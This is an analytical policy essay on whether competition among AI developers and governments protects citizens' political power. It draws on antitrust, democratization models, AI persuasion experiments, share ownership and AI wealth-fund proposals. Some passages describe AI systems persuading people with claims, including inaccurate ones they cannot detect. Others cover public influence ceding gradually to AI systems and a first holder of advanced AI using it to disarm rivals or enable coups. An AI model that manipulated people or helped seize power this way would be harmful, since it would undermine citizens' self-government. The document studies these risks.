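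Ordinary measures of concentration can miss cases where one owner controls several companies. Regulators often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares. A market split equally among four companies scores 0.25. If one owner controls two of them, the score is still 0.25 when regulators count each company separately, but 0.375 when they count those two as one. Carvalho proposes that regulators also measure how much of the economy each person or organisation controls, including through companies that own other companies.

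### Agreements between developers

Two developers might both want to test a dangerous model for another six months, but neither will wait if it expects the other to release first. An agreement to wait could make them and everyone else safer. Developers could also agree on security standards or warn each other about attacks.

The same cooperation can reduce rivalry that protects the public. Developers might agree on tests that newcomers cannot afford, or stop criticising one another. If five developers decided together what to disclose, they might be no more likely than a single developer to expose a dangerous practice. Developers that lobby for the same law also have less reason to seek allies among the public against each other.

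Agreements to keep prices high are easier to maintain when there are fewer companies. Suppose three developers have such an agreement and share $90 million a year in profit, so each earns $30 million. One could undercut the others and take the whole $90 million for a year, after which the agreement would collapse and profits would fall to zero. Keeping to the agreement pays if a developer values next year's profit at 67% or more of the same profit this year. With ten developers, each would earn only $9 million by cooperating, and the threshold would rise to 90%. Consolidation by other routes therefore makes collusion easier. But if cheating could give a developer a permanent lead, it would be worth far more than one year's profit, and even three companies might not be able to trust each other.

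Antitrust law is the main obstacle to private agreements of this kind. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Carvalho recalls that its purpose was partly political. Senator John Sherman argued that a country that would not accept an emperor should not accept "an autocrat of trade". From the 1970s, competition policy came to focus on harm to consumers, and Carvalho wants it to consider concentrated power again.

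Antitrust law has gaps. American courts generally protect joint lobbying, even for rules that would hurt the companies' competitors. Regulators can block a merger, but Korinek and Vipra note that one company can hire most of another's staff and license its technology, as Microsoft did with the developer Inflection. Undoing a merger may also come too late if the companies have already shared their secrets. Governments might exempt developers from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on safety, but Carvalho thinks this could also make it easier for them to collude on prices. A public regulator that set the safety rules itself could slow a dangerous race without asking developers to make private agreements with each other.

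Carvalho expects the AI industry to spend heavily on opposing stronger competition policy. He suggests that citizens may then have to rely on rivalry between elite factions, or on one sympathetic faction, to get such a policy adopted. This makes antitrust law less reliable as a defence, because political support for it may depend on the rivalry it is meant to protect.

### Absorption by a state

A government can take control of AI without nationalising anything. A government contract that provides half of a developer's income gives officials influence over what the developer builds. A government that owns shares in one developer gains when that company beats its rivals, even though the government also regulates those rivals. In an emergency, the government can give developers orders.

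Carvalho describes how this might happen in the United States. Officials who fear falling behind China first exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. They then provide money and favour the companies most likely to reach human-level AI first. They might restrict competition because it reduces the profits that pay for research and encourages developers to take risks with safety. Finally, the government takes charge of security, since a thief can copy a model without removing any equipment. Government backing lets the chosen companies borrow more cheaply and buy others, and eventually the industry and the state become indistinguishable.

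He offers this as a worst case, not a forecast, and a government might stop short of it. A government with only one supplier has to accept that supplier's prices and failures, so armed forces have reason to keep several in business. Legislators, courts and excluded companies may also resist. Officials could also fight over who controls the AI, in which case the elite would still be split, but within the government.

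### One country or the whole world

Control of AI can consolidate within a country while rivalry between countries continues or intensifies. In Carvalho's account, competition with China is a large part of why the United States would favour a few companies. The two countries could end up as hostile rivals, each with all its AI under one authority.

Governments outside those two countries have strong reasons not to depend on them. A foreign supplier could withdraw AI systems that do much of a country's work, and profits the government had hoped to tax could go abroad. Carvalho therefore recommends sovereign AI, meaning systems that a country owns and controls, and lists early efforts in Denmark, India, Japan and France. He argues that the United States would benefit too, because its allies would be stronger and an attack on American data centres would do less damage to all of them. But the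 Danish and Japanese supercomputers he mentions use Nvidia's chips, so for now they replace dependence on a foreign model with dependence on a foreign chip maker. Korinek and Vipra describe public programmes to reduce such dependence, including more than $50 billion in the United States, €43 billion in the European Union and a Chinese fund of $47.5 billion.

Rivalry between countries does less for citizens than rivalry within their own country. The Conservatives could give British householders the vote because they governed Britain, but a foreign government cannot enfranchise another country's citizens. It may expose abuses there, or release an open-weight model that people there can use without their own government's permission. But it does not need their votes, and their government can cite the foreign threat as a reason to keep its AI companies united.

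Several developers might also keep competing inside the United States while the rest of the world depended on them. American factions could still seek the support of American voters. Danish voters could replace their government, but if Denmark had no AI of its own, they would have little say over the systems the country relied on.

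## The view that rivals will stop needing the public

The holders of advanced AI could stay divided without citizens gaining anything from it. Two developers might spend decades fighting over contracts, chips and regulation. But if neither could improve its chances by winning over the public, neither would have a reason to offer the public anything. On this view, divisions among elites widened political rights in the past because ordinary people had something elites needed.

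### The threat of revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer people the vote mainly because they feared a revolution and had no cheaper way to prevent it. In their model a revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy for good, and the citizens share what is left. Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, gives a simple condition for when this is worthwhile. Citizens gain from a revolt when

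(share of income that goes to the rich) > (share of output that the revolt destroys).

Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, of which the rich receive 60 and the other citizens 40. A revolt that cut output by 45 units but gave those citizens all the rest would leave them with 55 units a year, 15 more than before.

The elite could try to prevent the revolt by sharing some of its income, but it has no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed. People may be able to organise during a slump, for example, and not during the recovery. Suppose the tax that citizens would choose adds 20 units a year to their income, an opportunity to revolt arises at random in one year out of ten, and people value next year's income at 90% of this year's. If the elite pays this amount only in the years when citizens could revolt, starting now, its payments are worth the same to them as 3.8 units every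 year. That raises their income from 40 to the equivalent of 43.8, well short of the 55 they could get by revolting. With the vote, they can set the tax every year and have 60, so they accept the vote instead of revolting.

The elite can offer less as revolt becomes more destructive:

| Output that a revolt destroys | Citizens' income after a revolt | Least the elite must offer |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 55 | The vote |
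| 58 | 42 | Payments in dangerous years |
| 65 | 35 | Nothing |

Citizens who can almost always threaten revolt may not get the vote either. If they could revolt in nine years out of ten, the payments would be worth 18.2 units a year, enough to prevent a revolt that left them with 55, and the elite could keep its power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state long before it had a democratic government.

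The table leaves out repression. When Acemoglu adds it to the model, the elite extends the franchise only if it would lose more by repressing. Greater inequality makes the elite more willing to repress, because voters in a more unequal country would choose higher taxes. In a very equal country, citizens have too little to gain from a revolt. Democracy therefore emerges in his model only at intermediate levels of inequality.

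AI could make revolt harder. Machines could replace police and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If revolutionaries captured a data centre, its owners might disable the models from abroad. But AI could also make revolt more attractive by increasing the share of income that goes to the rich. If the rich received 90 of every 100 units of income instead of 60, citizens would have only 10, and even a revolt that destroyed 65 units would leave them much better off. So making revolt more costly may not be enough to remove the threat. AI would have to make revolt almost hopeless or repression very cheap.

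### Fewer people to satisfy

A ruler may also lose interest in the public even if the danger of revolt doesn't change. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow argue that rulers spend money to keep their winning coalition loyal, and that the coalition's size affects what they buy.

A ruler who has 100 units and needs 50 supporters can give each of them 2 units. If the same money would buy a public good worth 4 units to every person in the country, the ruler does better to provide the public good. A ruler who needs only 10 supporters can give each of them 10 units, so this ruler does better to hand out private favours, and everyone else gets nothing. Lizzeri and Persico made a similar argument about favours, but theirs depended on how many people could vote, while this one depends on how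 many people the ruler needs.

A small coalition can also stay loyal for modest rewards if its members are easy to replace. Suppose a ruler needs 10 supporters and could choose them from 1,000 people. A supporter who helps a challenger take power has no guarantee of a place in the new coalition. If the challenger chooses at random from the same pool, the chance of a place is only 1%, compared with 50% if the pool had 20 people.

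A government that used AI to collect taxes, process applications and guard buildings could manage with far fewer officials and police. It might depend mainly on the people who controlled its data centres and could change its models' instructions. Rival factions would then compete for those people's support, perhaps with very generous payments, and the rest of the country would receive none of the money. But in a working democracy a government still needs enough votes to win an election, and automating the civil service does not reduce that number.

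### Governments and companies that live off AI

Governments that get most of their money from oil can pay their bills without a productive workforce. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI that can do people's jobs to have a similar effect. They argue that companies and governments now invest in ordinary people because they get a return. A company trains workers who then earn it money, and a government pays for schools whose pupils later pay taxes. If the income comes from AI instead, companies and governments lose this reason to invest in people.

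For example, a government might spend 10 units on schools and collect an extra 15 units in tax when the pupils grow up and work. If AI then does most jobs and schooling adds only 3 units to future taxes, the government loses 7 units. It could still pay for schools because it cared about children or feared the voters, but it would no longer do so to raise revenue. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that automation also closes the ways people without money could once rise, so the people in charge when it happens may stay in charge.

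Kulveit and colleagues make a broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). According to the summary in *Position* (2026), they think governments respond to citizens largely because human activity drives the economy, and would respond much less if AI drove it instead. Nobody would need to seize power, because the public's influence would shrink each time a company or government replaced people with AI that was cheaper or better. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would speed this up, because an organisation that kept people in charge could lose to one that didn't. Rivalry would then help weaken the public, and the elites might eventually lose control to the systems they had adopted.

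*Position* also makes the comparison with oil, and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, where the government has spent oil money on public jobs and subsidies for its citizens. But Saudi citizens do not elect a national legislature. This suggests that a government with its own income may still provide for people materially but have little reason to share power with them.

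Based on this comparison, *Position* recommends taxing AI early, while governments still have reasons to care what citizens want. The same reasoning would apply to political rights, which people would do better to obtain while they still have something to bargain with.

### From 20 points to 2

In the earlier example, public support added 20 percentage points to a faction's chance of winning a prize worth 100 units, so the faction would grant a right that meant giving up 15 units. If that support adds only 2 points, it is worth 2 units, and the faction refuses to grant the right. The faction stops courting the public once public support adds less than 15 points, even though that would still improve its chance of winning.

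The public's contribution could fall this far even if the public became no weaker. Suppose each faction's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' total strength. A faction with 40 units of strength facing a rival with 60 has a 40% chance. If the public joins it with another 50 units, it has 90 of 150 units and a 60% chance.

Now suppose AI makes both factions 15 times as strong, with 600 and 900 units, while the public still has 50. The first faction again has a 40% chance on its own. With the public's help it has 650 of 1,550 units, which gives it a chance of about 42%. The factions are as evenly matched as before and may be just as hostile to each other, but the public's support now adds only about 2 points.

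A larger prize would make up for this only if the concession didn't grow with it. The concession is to let voters decide how the winner uses its AI, and the winner would probably give up more by doing so if the prize were larger.

### Persuasion instead of concessions

A faction might need votes as much as ever and still not have to offer anything for them. Suppose public support is again worth 20 units to the faction. Winning it by granting a new right takes 15 units, leaving a net gain of 5. If an AI system can win the same support through conversation using only 3 units, the faction gains 17 and keeps its power intact.

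Kunievsky's *Polarization by Design* (2025) models what elites would do if they could shift opinion cheaply. In each period, the governing elite wants one of two policies, and it may want the other in the next period. The elite can adopt a policy only if at least half of the public supports it. It can pay to change people's minds, but each additional person costs more to convince than the last.

For example, suppose the elite values getting its way at 100 units, and shifting opinion by *x* percentage points costs *x*²/4 units. The elite will then shift opinion by at most 20 points, because 20²/4 = 100. If 35% of people support its policy, it can raise support to 50% for about 56 units. If only 20% do, reaching 50% would cost 225 units, which is more than the policy is worth to the elite, so a large majority can still block it. If AI cuts the cost of persuasion to a tenth, a shift of 50 points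 costs 62.5 units, and the elite can overcome even unanimous opposition.

A single elite in this model prefers an evenly divided public. If 70% of people support today's policy and the elite later wants the other one, it has to move opinion by 20 points. If opinion is split evenly, the elite can choose either policy without moving opinion. So it may even reduce support for a policy it currently likes. Kunievsky calls this a "polarization pull", although by polarization he means only how evenly people are split, not how much they dislike each other.

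He then adds a second elite that always wants the opposite policy, and the two take turns in power. An even split is now risky for the elite in office, because its rival can reverse the policy at no cost. The elite in office may do better to raise support to 70%, where reversing the policy would cost the rival as much as the rival would gain. Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock". Rivalry can therefore give elites a reason to maintain a broad consensus, although one of them has chosen what that consensus is.

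Very cheap persuasion removes this protection. If persuasion cost a tenth of the original amount, the rival could reverse even 100% support, so no level of support would be safe. In Kunievsky's numerical results for a long contest, opinion likewise returns to an even split when persuasion becomes cheap enough. The elites still oppose each other and need a majority, but whichever one holds office can produce it.

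In Kunievsky's model, however, elites take turns automatically, so voters never choose who governs. Only the elite in office can change opinion, and opinion then stays where that elite left it. In a real election, both sides campaign at once, and their efforts may partly cancel out. People may also return to their old views.

Some of the best evidence on how persuasive AI is comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and the University of Oxford. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and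 nobody told the participants whether they were talking to an AI or a human.

Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, AI moved people about 13 points towards the proposal. Ordinary people moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, although they had helped choose the topics and had spent about eight hours preparing. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

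AI seems to owe much of this advantage to speed. It wrote almost 300 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write at the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than coached debaters. Unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed version. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell when their partner said something untrue.

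In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. AI can therefore change small financial decisions as well as stated opinions.

The effects faded, though. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

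So a faction could not win a lasting majority with one round of conversations. It would have to keep talking to people, or talk to them just before they voted. It would also have to get their attention, which these experiments did by paying participants. But 1.9 points could decide a close election, and repeated conversations might have a larger effect.

The experiments compared AI with humans. They did not test two AI systems arguing for opposite sides, though rival factions would probably each use AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides had equal access, AI companies could favour one of them by deciding which positions their models will argue for. They also think that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. The effect on citizens may depend greatly on whether AI holders sell the same persuasive ability to everyone.

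### While elections decide who governs

An unemployed person's vote counts as much as an engineer's. In the example where AI made each faction 15 times as strong, the public mattered less because its 50 units were small compared with everything else. But a faction that owns 15 times as many machines does not get 15 times as many votes. If an election decides which faction governs, public support can still add 20 percentage points to a faction's chance of winning after AI has taken over most work.

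Parties already compete for people who do little paid work. In 2010 the British government promised to raise the state pension each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5%, and later governments have largely kept that policy. Pensioners cannot strike, but many vote. Norway was already a democracy when oil companies found its first large field in 1969, and it has remained one. Neither example fully answers the pessimists, because many pensioners have savings and working relatives, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes. But both suggest that people with secure votes don't need to threaten the government's income to get its attention.

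Acemoglu and Robinson's model also partly supports this reply. Citizens in the model want the vote because their power to revolt is temporary and political institutions last longer. If people already have the vote when AI arrives, they may keep their influence even if revolt later becomes impossible. But the model assumes that elites can't take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen, and argue that excluding people becomes harder once they have the vote and have formed parties.

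Elites can also leave the vote in place and spend more to get their way. Acemoglu presents another model, based on later work with Robinson, in which members of an elite buy influence over policy. Suppose there are ten members, each unit of money buys one unit of power, and democracy gives citizens an extra 20 units of power. Each member then spends 2 units more than under a dictatorship, and the elite gets its preferred policy exactly as often as before. The result depends on the elite always finding this extra spending worthwhile.

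In the same model, a larger elite controls policy less often, because each member receives a smaller share of what the elite gains and so has less reason to spend on influence. By this reasoning, consolidation among AI holders would weaken voters even if elections continued, because each of a few large owners would have more to gain from that spending than each of many small ones.

Whether rivals keep competing through elections depends on what the loser can do instead. Suppose holding power is worth 100 units, and a faction that has just lost has a 45% chance of winning next time. Waiting is then worth 45 units. If a coup has a 30% chance of success and the faction would lose 20 units either way, attempting it is worth 10, so the faction waits. If AI-controlled weapons raised the chance to 80% and reduced the loss to 10 units, the coup would be worth 70, more than waiting. A government that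 expected to lose the next election could make the same calculation.

Today a coup needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and they can refuse. That protection would weaken if machines replaced them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought that expects the first holder of sufficiently advanced AI to be able to disarm all its opponents with little loss to itself. The paper adds that a state which won the race to build such AI might not remain stable internally. If this school is right, elections would survive only as long as the winner allowed them.

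Rivals could also protect elections out of self-interest. Each faction may prefer losing an election to living permanently under a rival's rule, and may have enough computing power, money or allies in the armed forces to make a coup by that rival risky. This arrangement works best when no faction is confident of winning by force. Citizens would then depend on a balance of power among elites to keep their votes meaningful, and those votes would give the elites a reason to keep courting them.

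### Whether abundance calms the rivals

AI might produce so much wealth that losing a political contest no longer matters much. Conceding 15 units is a large loss for a faction with 100, but a faction with 10,000 might hardly notice it. If conceding 15 units felt like losing 1, the richer faction would make the concession even for public support worth only 2. A faction that lost an election would also still be rich, so it would have less reason to overturn the result.

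However, wealth doesn't remove the difference between winning and losing. If the winner receives 10,000 units and the loser 1,000, both are richer than before, but they are fighting over 9,000 units instead of perhaps 80. In Acemoglu's model of bought influence, elites spend more on power and hold it more often when they gain more from controlling policy. The model treats every extra unit of money as equally valuable, so it leaves out the main reason to expect abundance to reduce conflict, which is that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot.

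How far abundance calms the rivals therefore depends partly on what they want. More production can give every faction houses, medicine and computing power, but it can't put two factions in command of the same army. Wealth also won't make a faction feel much safer if it fears prison or permanent exclusion should it lose.

An income for every citizen could cost so little, relative to the wealth of AI holders, that a faction would offer it in return for very little support. The faction would be more reluctant to offer a law that let voters replace the people who control AI, because if it won, it could then lose most of what it had fought for.

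## The view that share ownership makes AI owners a mass group

Many citizens own shares in AI companies, and they don't need a friendly faction among the holders of AI to grant them part of the profits. If nearly everyone became an owner, it would matter less whether rival holders of AI needed the public.

### Drucker's claim about pension funds

The management writer Peter Drucker made this argument about American industry in *The Unseen Revolution* (1976). If socialism means that workers own the means of production, he wrote, then the United States was the first truly socialist country. He estimated that employees of American businesses owned at least 25% of those businesses' shares through their pension funds, and that the pension funds of public employees, teachers and the self-employed owned at least another 10%. Workers had gained this ownership without a revolution, because employers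 had put money aside for pensions and fund managers had bought shares with it. Drucker expected pension funds to own half or more of the shares by 1985.

Most of those pensions promised a fixed income, which weakened the claim. If a fund's shares doubled in price, the employer could pay less into the fund while the worker got the same pension. Most private employers have since replaced fixed pensions with individual accounts, called 401(k) plans, which give a worker whatever her investments are worth. Today's savers therefore share more fully in the gains and losses of ownership than the workers Drucker described, although fund managers still usually cast the votes that come with the shares.

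### How savers come to own AI companies

Few of these savers decided to invest in AI. Hera Hyeonseo Lee, in an article first published by the University of Chicago's ProMarket in May 2026, describes how they came to do so through workplace retirement plans. Since 2006, US law has encouraged employers to enrol workers in these plans automatically and let them opt out. The plan usually puts their money in a target-date fund, which moves gradually from shares to bonds as they approach retirement. Vanguard, a large investment company, reported that 61% of the plans it ran in 2024 enrolled workers automatically, and that 94% of eligible workers in those plans took part. Across all Vanguard's plans, 84% of savers had money in target-date funds.

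These funds often buy shares in proportion to each company's value, so savers own more of whatever has risen most. Suppose AI companies are worth 20 units and all other companies 80. If the AI companies triple in value and the others stay the same, the AI companies' share of such a fund rises from 20% to 43% without any saver buying or selling. Something similar has happened to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Lee reports that its ten largest companies, nearly all closely involved in AI, grew from about 19% of its value in 2015 to nearly 41% in 2025.

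She concludes that about 40 cents of each dollar saved in a target-date fund that tracks this index go to ten companies. Most target-date funds also hold bonds and foreign shares, so the figure is usually lower. If half of a fund is in large American companies, those ten make up about 20% of it, or $10,000 of a $50,000 account.

Savers have had less access to AI developers that haven't listed their shares. Brotman (2026), in *I've spent 25 years in venture capital*, complains that such companies now do much of their growing before ordinary people can invest in them. If a developer grows from $1 billion to $500 billion as a private company and then doubles after listing, its first investors multiply their money a thousandfold, while savers who buy at listing only double theirs. Some savers already have a small indirect stake through shares in Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, or in Amazon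 or Google, which own parts of Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were both moving towards listing their shares. Once index funds buy those shares, millions more people will own a little of each company without having chosen to.

### What a large group of owners would want

Someone who owns a little of everything has different interests from a founder whose wealth is all in one AI company. Suppose a safety rule would lower the value of AI companies by 2%, but also cut the chance of an accident that would halve the value of every company, from 3% to 1%. The founder would lose 2% of his wealth to the rule and gain protection worth 1% (2 percentage points × 50%), so he opposes it. A saver with 20% of her money in AI companies and the rest in other companies would lose only 0.4% and gain the same 1%, so she should support the rule, even before counting her own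 safety.

This may be the best reason to welcome wide ownership. If savers could act on their interests as owners, they would be a group that profits from AI and still wants it to be safe.

Wide share ownership, however, gives rival developers little reason to compete for savers' support. A saver with equal stakes in two developers gains the same whichever one wins. But the two can appeal to her together if both want to avoid a tax or regulation that would lower the value of her savings.

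### A constituency nobody organised

Lee argues that savers already protect large AI companies in this way. If Congress broke up Alphabet, Google's parent company, or limited the data companies could use for training, AI shares might fall. Millions of people would immediately see the loss in their retirement accounts, while benefits such as more competition or privacy would be harder to see and take longer to arrive. She writes that no senator wants to explain why their vote cost constituents 15% of their retirement savings. Savers don't have to organise, or even know what they own, for politicians to worry about them.

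The AI companies would then gain savers as popular allies without spending anything to win them over, because the savers' support would come from a default that their employers chose. Wide ownership could therefore protect the few people who control the companies.

Lee adds that low wages make the problem worse, because workers who can't save much depend more on investment returns. Some may be investing in companies that profit by replacing them. Her remedies include larger state pensions and funds that give every company equal weight. In an equal-weight fund of 500 companies, the ten largest would make up 2% of the total instead of 40%.

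She doesn't test whether politicians hold back for this reason, and the losses she imagines are large. The ten largest companies in the S&P 500 would have to lose about 37% of their value to cut an account invested entirely in the index by 15%. If they made up only 20% of the account, they would have to lose 75%. A breakup also doesn't have to destroy value, since shareholders receive shares in the new companies. When the US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, the shares of its successors soon rose.

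For most workers, a job is also worth far more than a few AI shares. If a worker on $50,000 a year has $10,000 in AI companies and their value triples, she gains $20,000, less than five months' pay. If AI permanently replaced her, the shares would make up for little of her lost income. Her shares give her a reason to oppose rules that hurt AI companies, but her wages usually give her a stronger reason to support rules that would protect her job.

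American officials have been willing to challenge widely owned companies. Between 2020 and 2024 the federal government brought antitrust cases against Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple, even though tens of millions of people held shares in them through retirement accounts. Concern for these savers may still have made officials more cautious about what to demand, which would be harder to detect than a decision not to sue.

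### Do shares change how people vote?

Politicians might worry about savers even if owning shares didn't change savers' opinions, but the political effect could be larger if it did. In *Valuing Peace* (2019), Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo tested whether owning financial assets changes political views in an experiment with 1,345 Israeli voters. Before the March 2015 election, they gave randomly chosen participants Israeli or Palestinian financial assets worth roughly $50 or $100 and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks, without sending any political messages. Those who received assets were roughly five percentage points more likely than a control group to vote for parties that favoured the peace process.

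The money at stake was small, and no participant's vote could raise the value of their portfolio. Jha and Shayo attribute the change mainly to learning. People who followed the market became more aware of what conflict could cost the whole economy and less opposed to concessions for peace.

In *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (2021), Margalit and Shayo gave a national sample of people in England money to invest over six weeks. They randomly assigned participants to groups to separate the effect of shares from the effects of other investments and of receiving money. People who invested in shares moved to the right on equality, personal responsibility and economic policy. They also seemed to become more familiar with markets and less suspicious of them.

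Owning shares moved Israelis towards left-wing parties and the English towards right-wing ideas, so it is hard to predict how owning shares in AI companies would affect people's politics. People who followed their AI shares might come to trust the companies more and oppose regulation, or they might learn how much a serious accident could cost them and support regulation.

Workers whom an employer enrols by default may not know what they own, whereas the participants in both experiments knew and made repeated decisions about it. If shares change people's minds by making them pay attention, a worker who never opens her statements may not change at all. Her situation is closer to one that Markku Kaustia, Samuli Knüpfer and Sami Torstila studied in Finland. Their paper, *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* (2016), looked at customer-owned companies that became listed companies, which made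 many customers shareholders without their setting out to invest. The vote for right-of-centre parties then rose by about two percentage points in the affected areas. Conversions that didn't lead to a listing had no similar effect. People apparently don't have to choose shares to be influenced by them, but it may matter that they can see they own them.

Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government tried to create shareholders on a much larger scale in the 1980s. It sold British Telecom, British Gas and other state companies partly to the public, and the number of shareholders rose from about three million in 1979 to roughly eleven million by the early 1990s. People who bought shares were more likely to vote Conservative, but many had done so before they bought any. Anthony Heath and colleagues followed voters from one election to the next for *Understanding Political Change* (1991) and concluded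 that the spread of share ownership explained little of the party's success.

Later events in Britain are some evidence against Lee's argument. The Labour Party won the 1997 election after promising a one-off tax on the privatised utilities, and collected about £5 billion from them. Millions of people owned shares in those companies, but many more were customers. But Labour had given up on taking most of the companies back into public ownership, and the new shareholders may have been one reason. Mass ownership might similarly allow a government to tax AI companies while making it harder to take control of them.

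### Proposals to make everyone an owner

People without a retirement account now own little of AI. A law could make them owners, and the United States has taken a small step in this direction. Under a law passed in 2025, each child born from 2025 to 2028 can receive an account with $1,000 from the government. The money must be invested in funds that track American shares. If AI companies make up 40% of such a fund, the child starts with about $400 of their shares.

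In June 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a far larger proposal, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825). It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, the chips and other equipment in them, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Each company would have to issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half of the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, so an owner of 10% would be left with 5%.

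Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that humanity should benefit from the wealth AI creates because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. But the bill would also transfer control, because the fund would receive half of every class of share. A founder with 61% of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta, would be left with about 30.5% while the fund held 50%, so he could no longer win a vote that the fund opposed.

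A commission of seven people would cast the fund's votes and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would appoint them, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the leaders of the majority in each chamber of Congress. No more than four could belong to the same party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission's aims would be workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and its board representatives could pursue these even if that reduced profit. The commission would have to publish its votes at least every three months.

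The bill would also require companies to separate their AI business from their other businesses within 90 days. This would make clear which shares the public was getting, but 90 days is very little time to divide a company such as Google, which uses AI in its search engine and many other products.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund. The fund would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth, according to the proposal as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

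OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company, according to a report covered in July in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also suggested that other leading developers contribute similar stakes to a government-run fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026).

How much citizens would get depends heavily on the size of these stakes. The summary from Sanders's office, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, estimates that his fund would start with $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The table extends this estimate to smaller stakes, assuming 340 million people, a value of $850 billion for OpenAI and a payout of 5% a year.

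| Public stake | Value of the fund | Value per person | Payment per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.5 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of every company the bill covers | $700 billion | about $2,060 | about $100 |
| 50% of every company the bill covers | $7 trillion | about $20,600 | about $1,030 |

Even the largest payment would not replace a salary, though it could grow if the companies do. The figures also depend on share prices, which the bill might lower.

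The payments in the last row might be hard to fund, since many fast-growing companies pay shareholders little or nothing. If the companies paid out 1% of their value each year, the fund would receive $70 billion, while the promised payments would cost $350 billion. Under the bill, no payment can require the fund to sell its shares, and the bill doesn't identify another source of money.

Under the bill, one of Lee's savers with $10,000 in the affected companies would lose about $5,000 because the new shares would halve her stake, but she would gain an interest in the fund worth about $20,600 on paper. Only people with more than about $41,000 in these companies would lose more than they gained, so most savers with small accounts would have a financial reason to support the bill. However, they could never sell their interest in the fund, whereas they could sell their own shares whenever their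 plan allowed it.

Anthropic (2026) prefers to start with individual accounts. Its June 2026 economic policy framework recommends extending the new children's accounts towards all working-age adults, beginning with young workers and people in jobs most exposed to AI. Governments could fund the accounts partly with shares in AI companies, and account holders could withdraw money to retrain or move. The framework does not specify how much equity companies should give or who would vote the shares. It lists AI sovereign wealth funds only among measures that might become necessary if unemployment rose above historical peaks, a situation for which Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

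S. 4825 nevertheless lists Anthropic among the industry's supporters of a fund. The words it attributes to the company come from Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025), which collected other people's ideas and stated that they did not necessarily represent the company's position.

### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals had become law by late November 2026. The last action BillTrack50 (2026) lists for S. 4825 is its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June, the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won control in the November elections, but the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so Sanders would have to introduce it again. President Donald Trump could then veto it if Congress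 passed it. If it became law, companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

Trump has shown interest in public stakes of a different kind. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that Trump planned to meet AI companies about giving Americans shares in them, but that no legal mechanism for this existed. The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had released no details by July. In November Trump said it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake in Nvidia, although *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (IBTimes UK, 2026) noted that he announced no plan.

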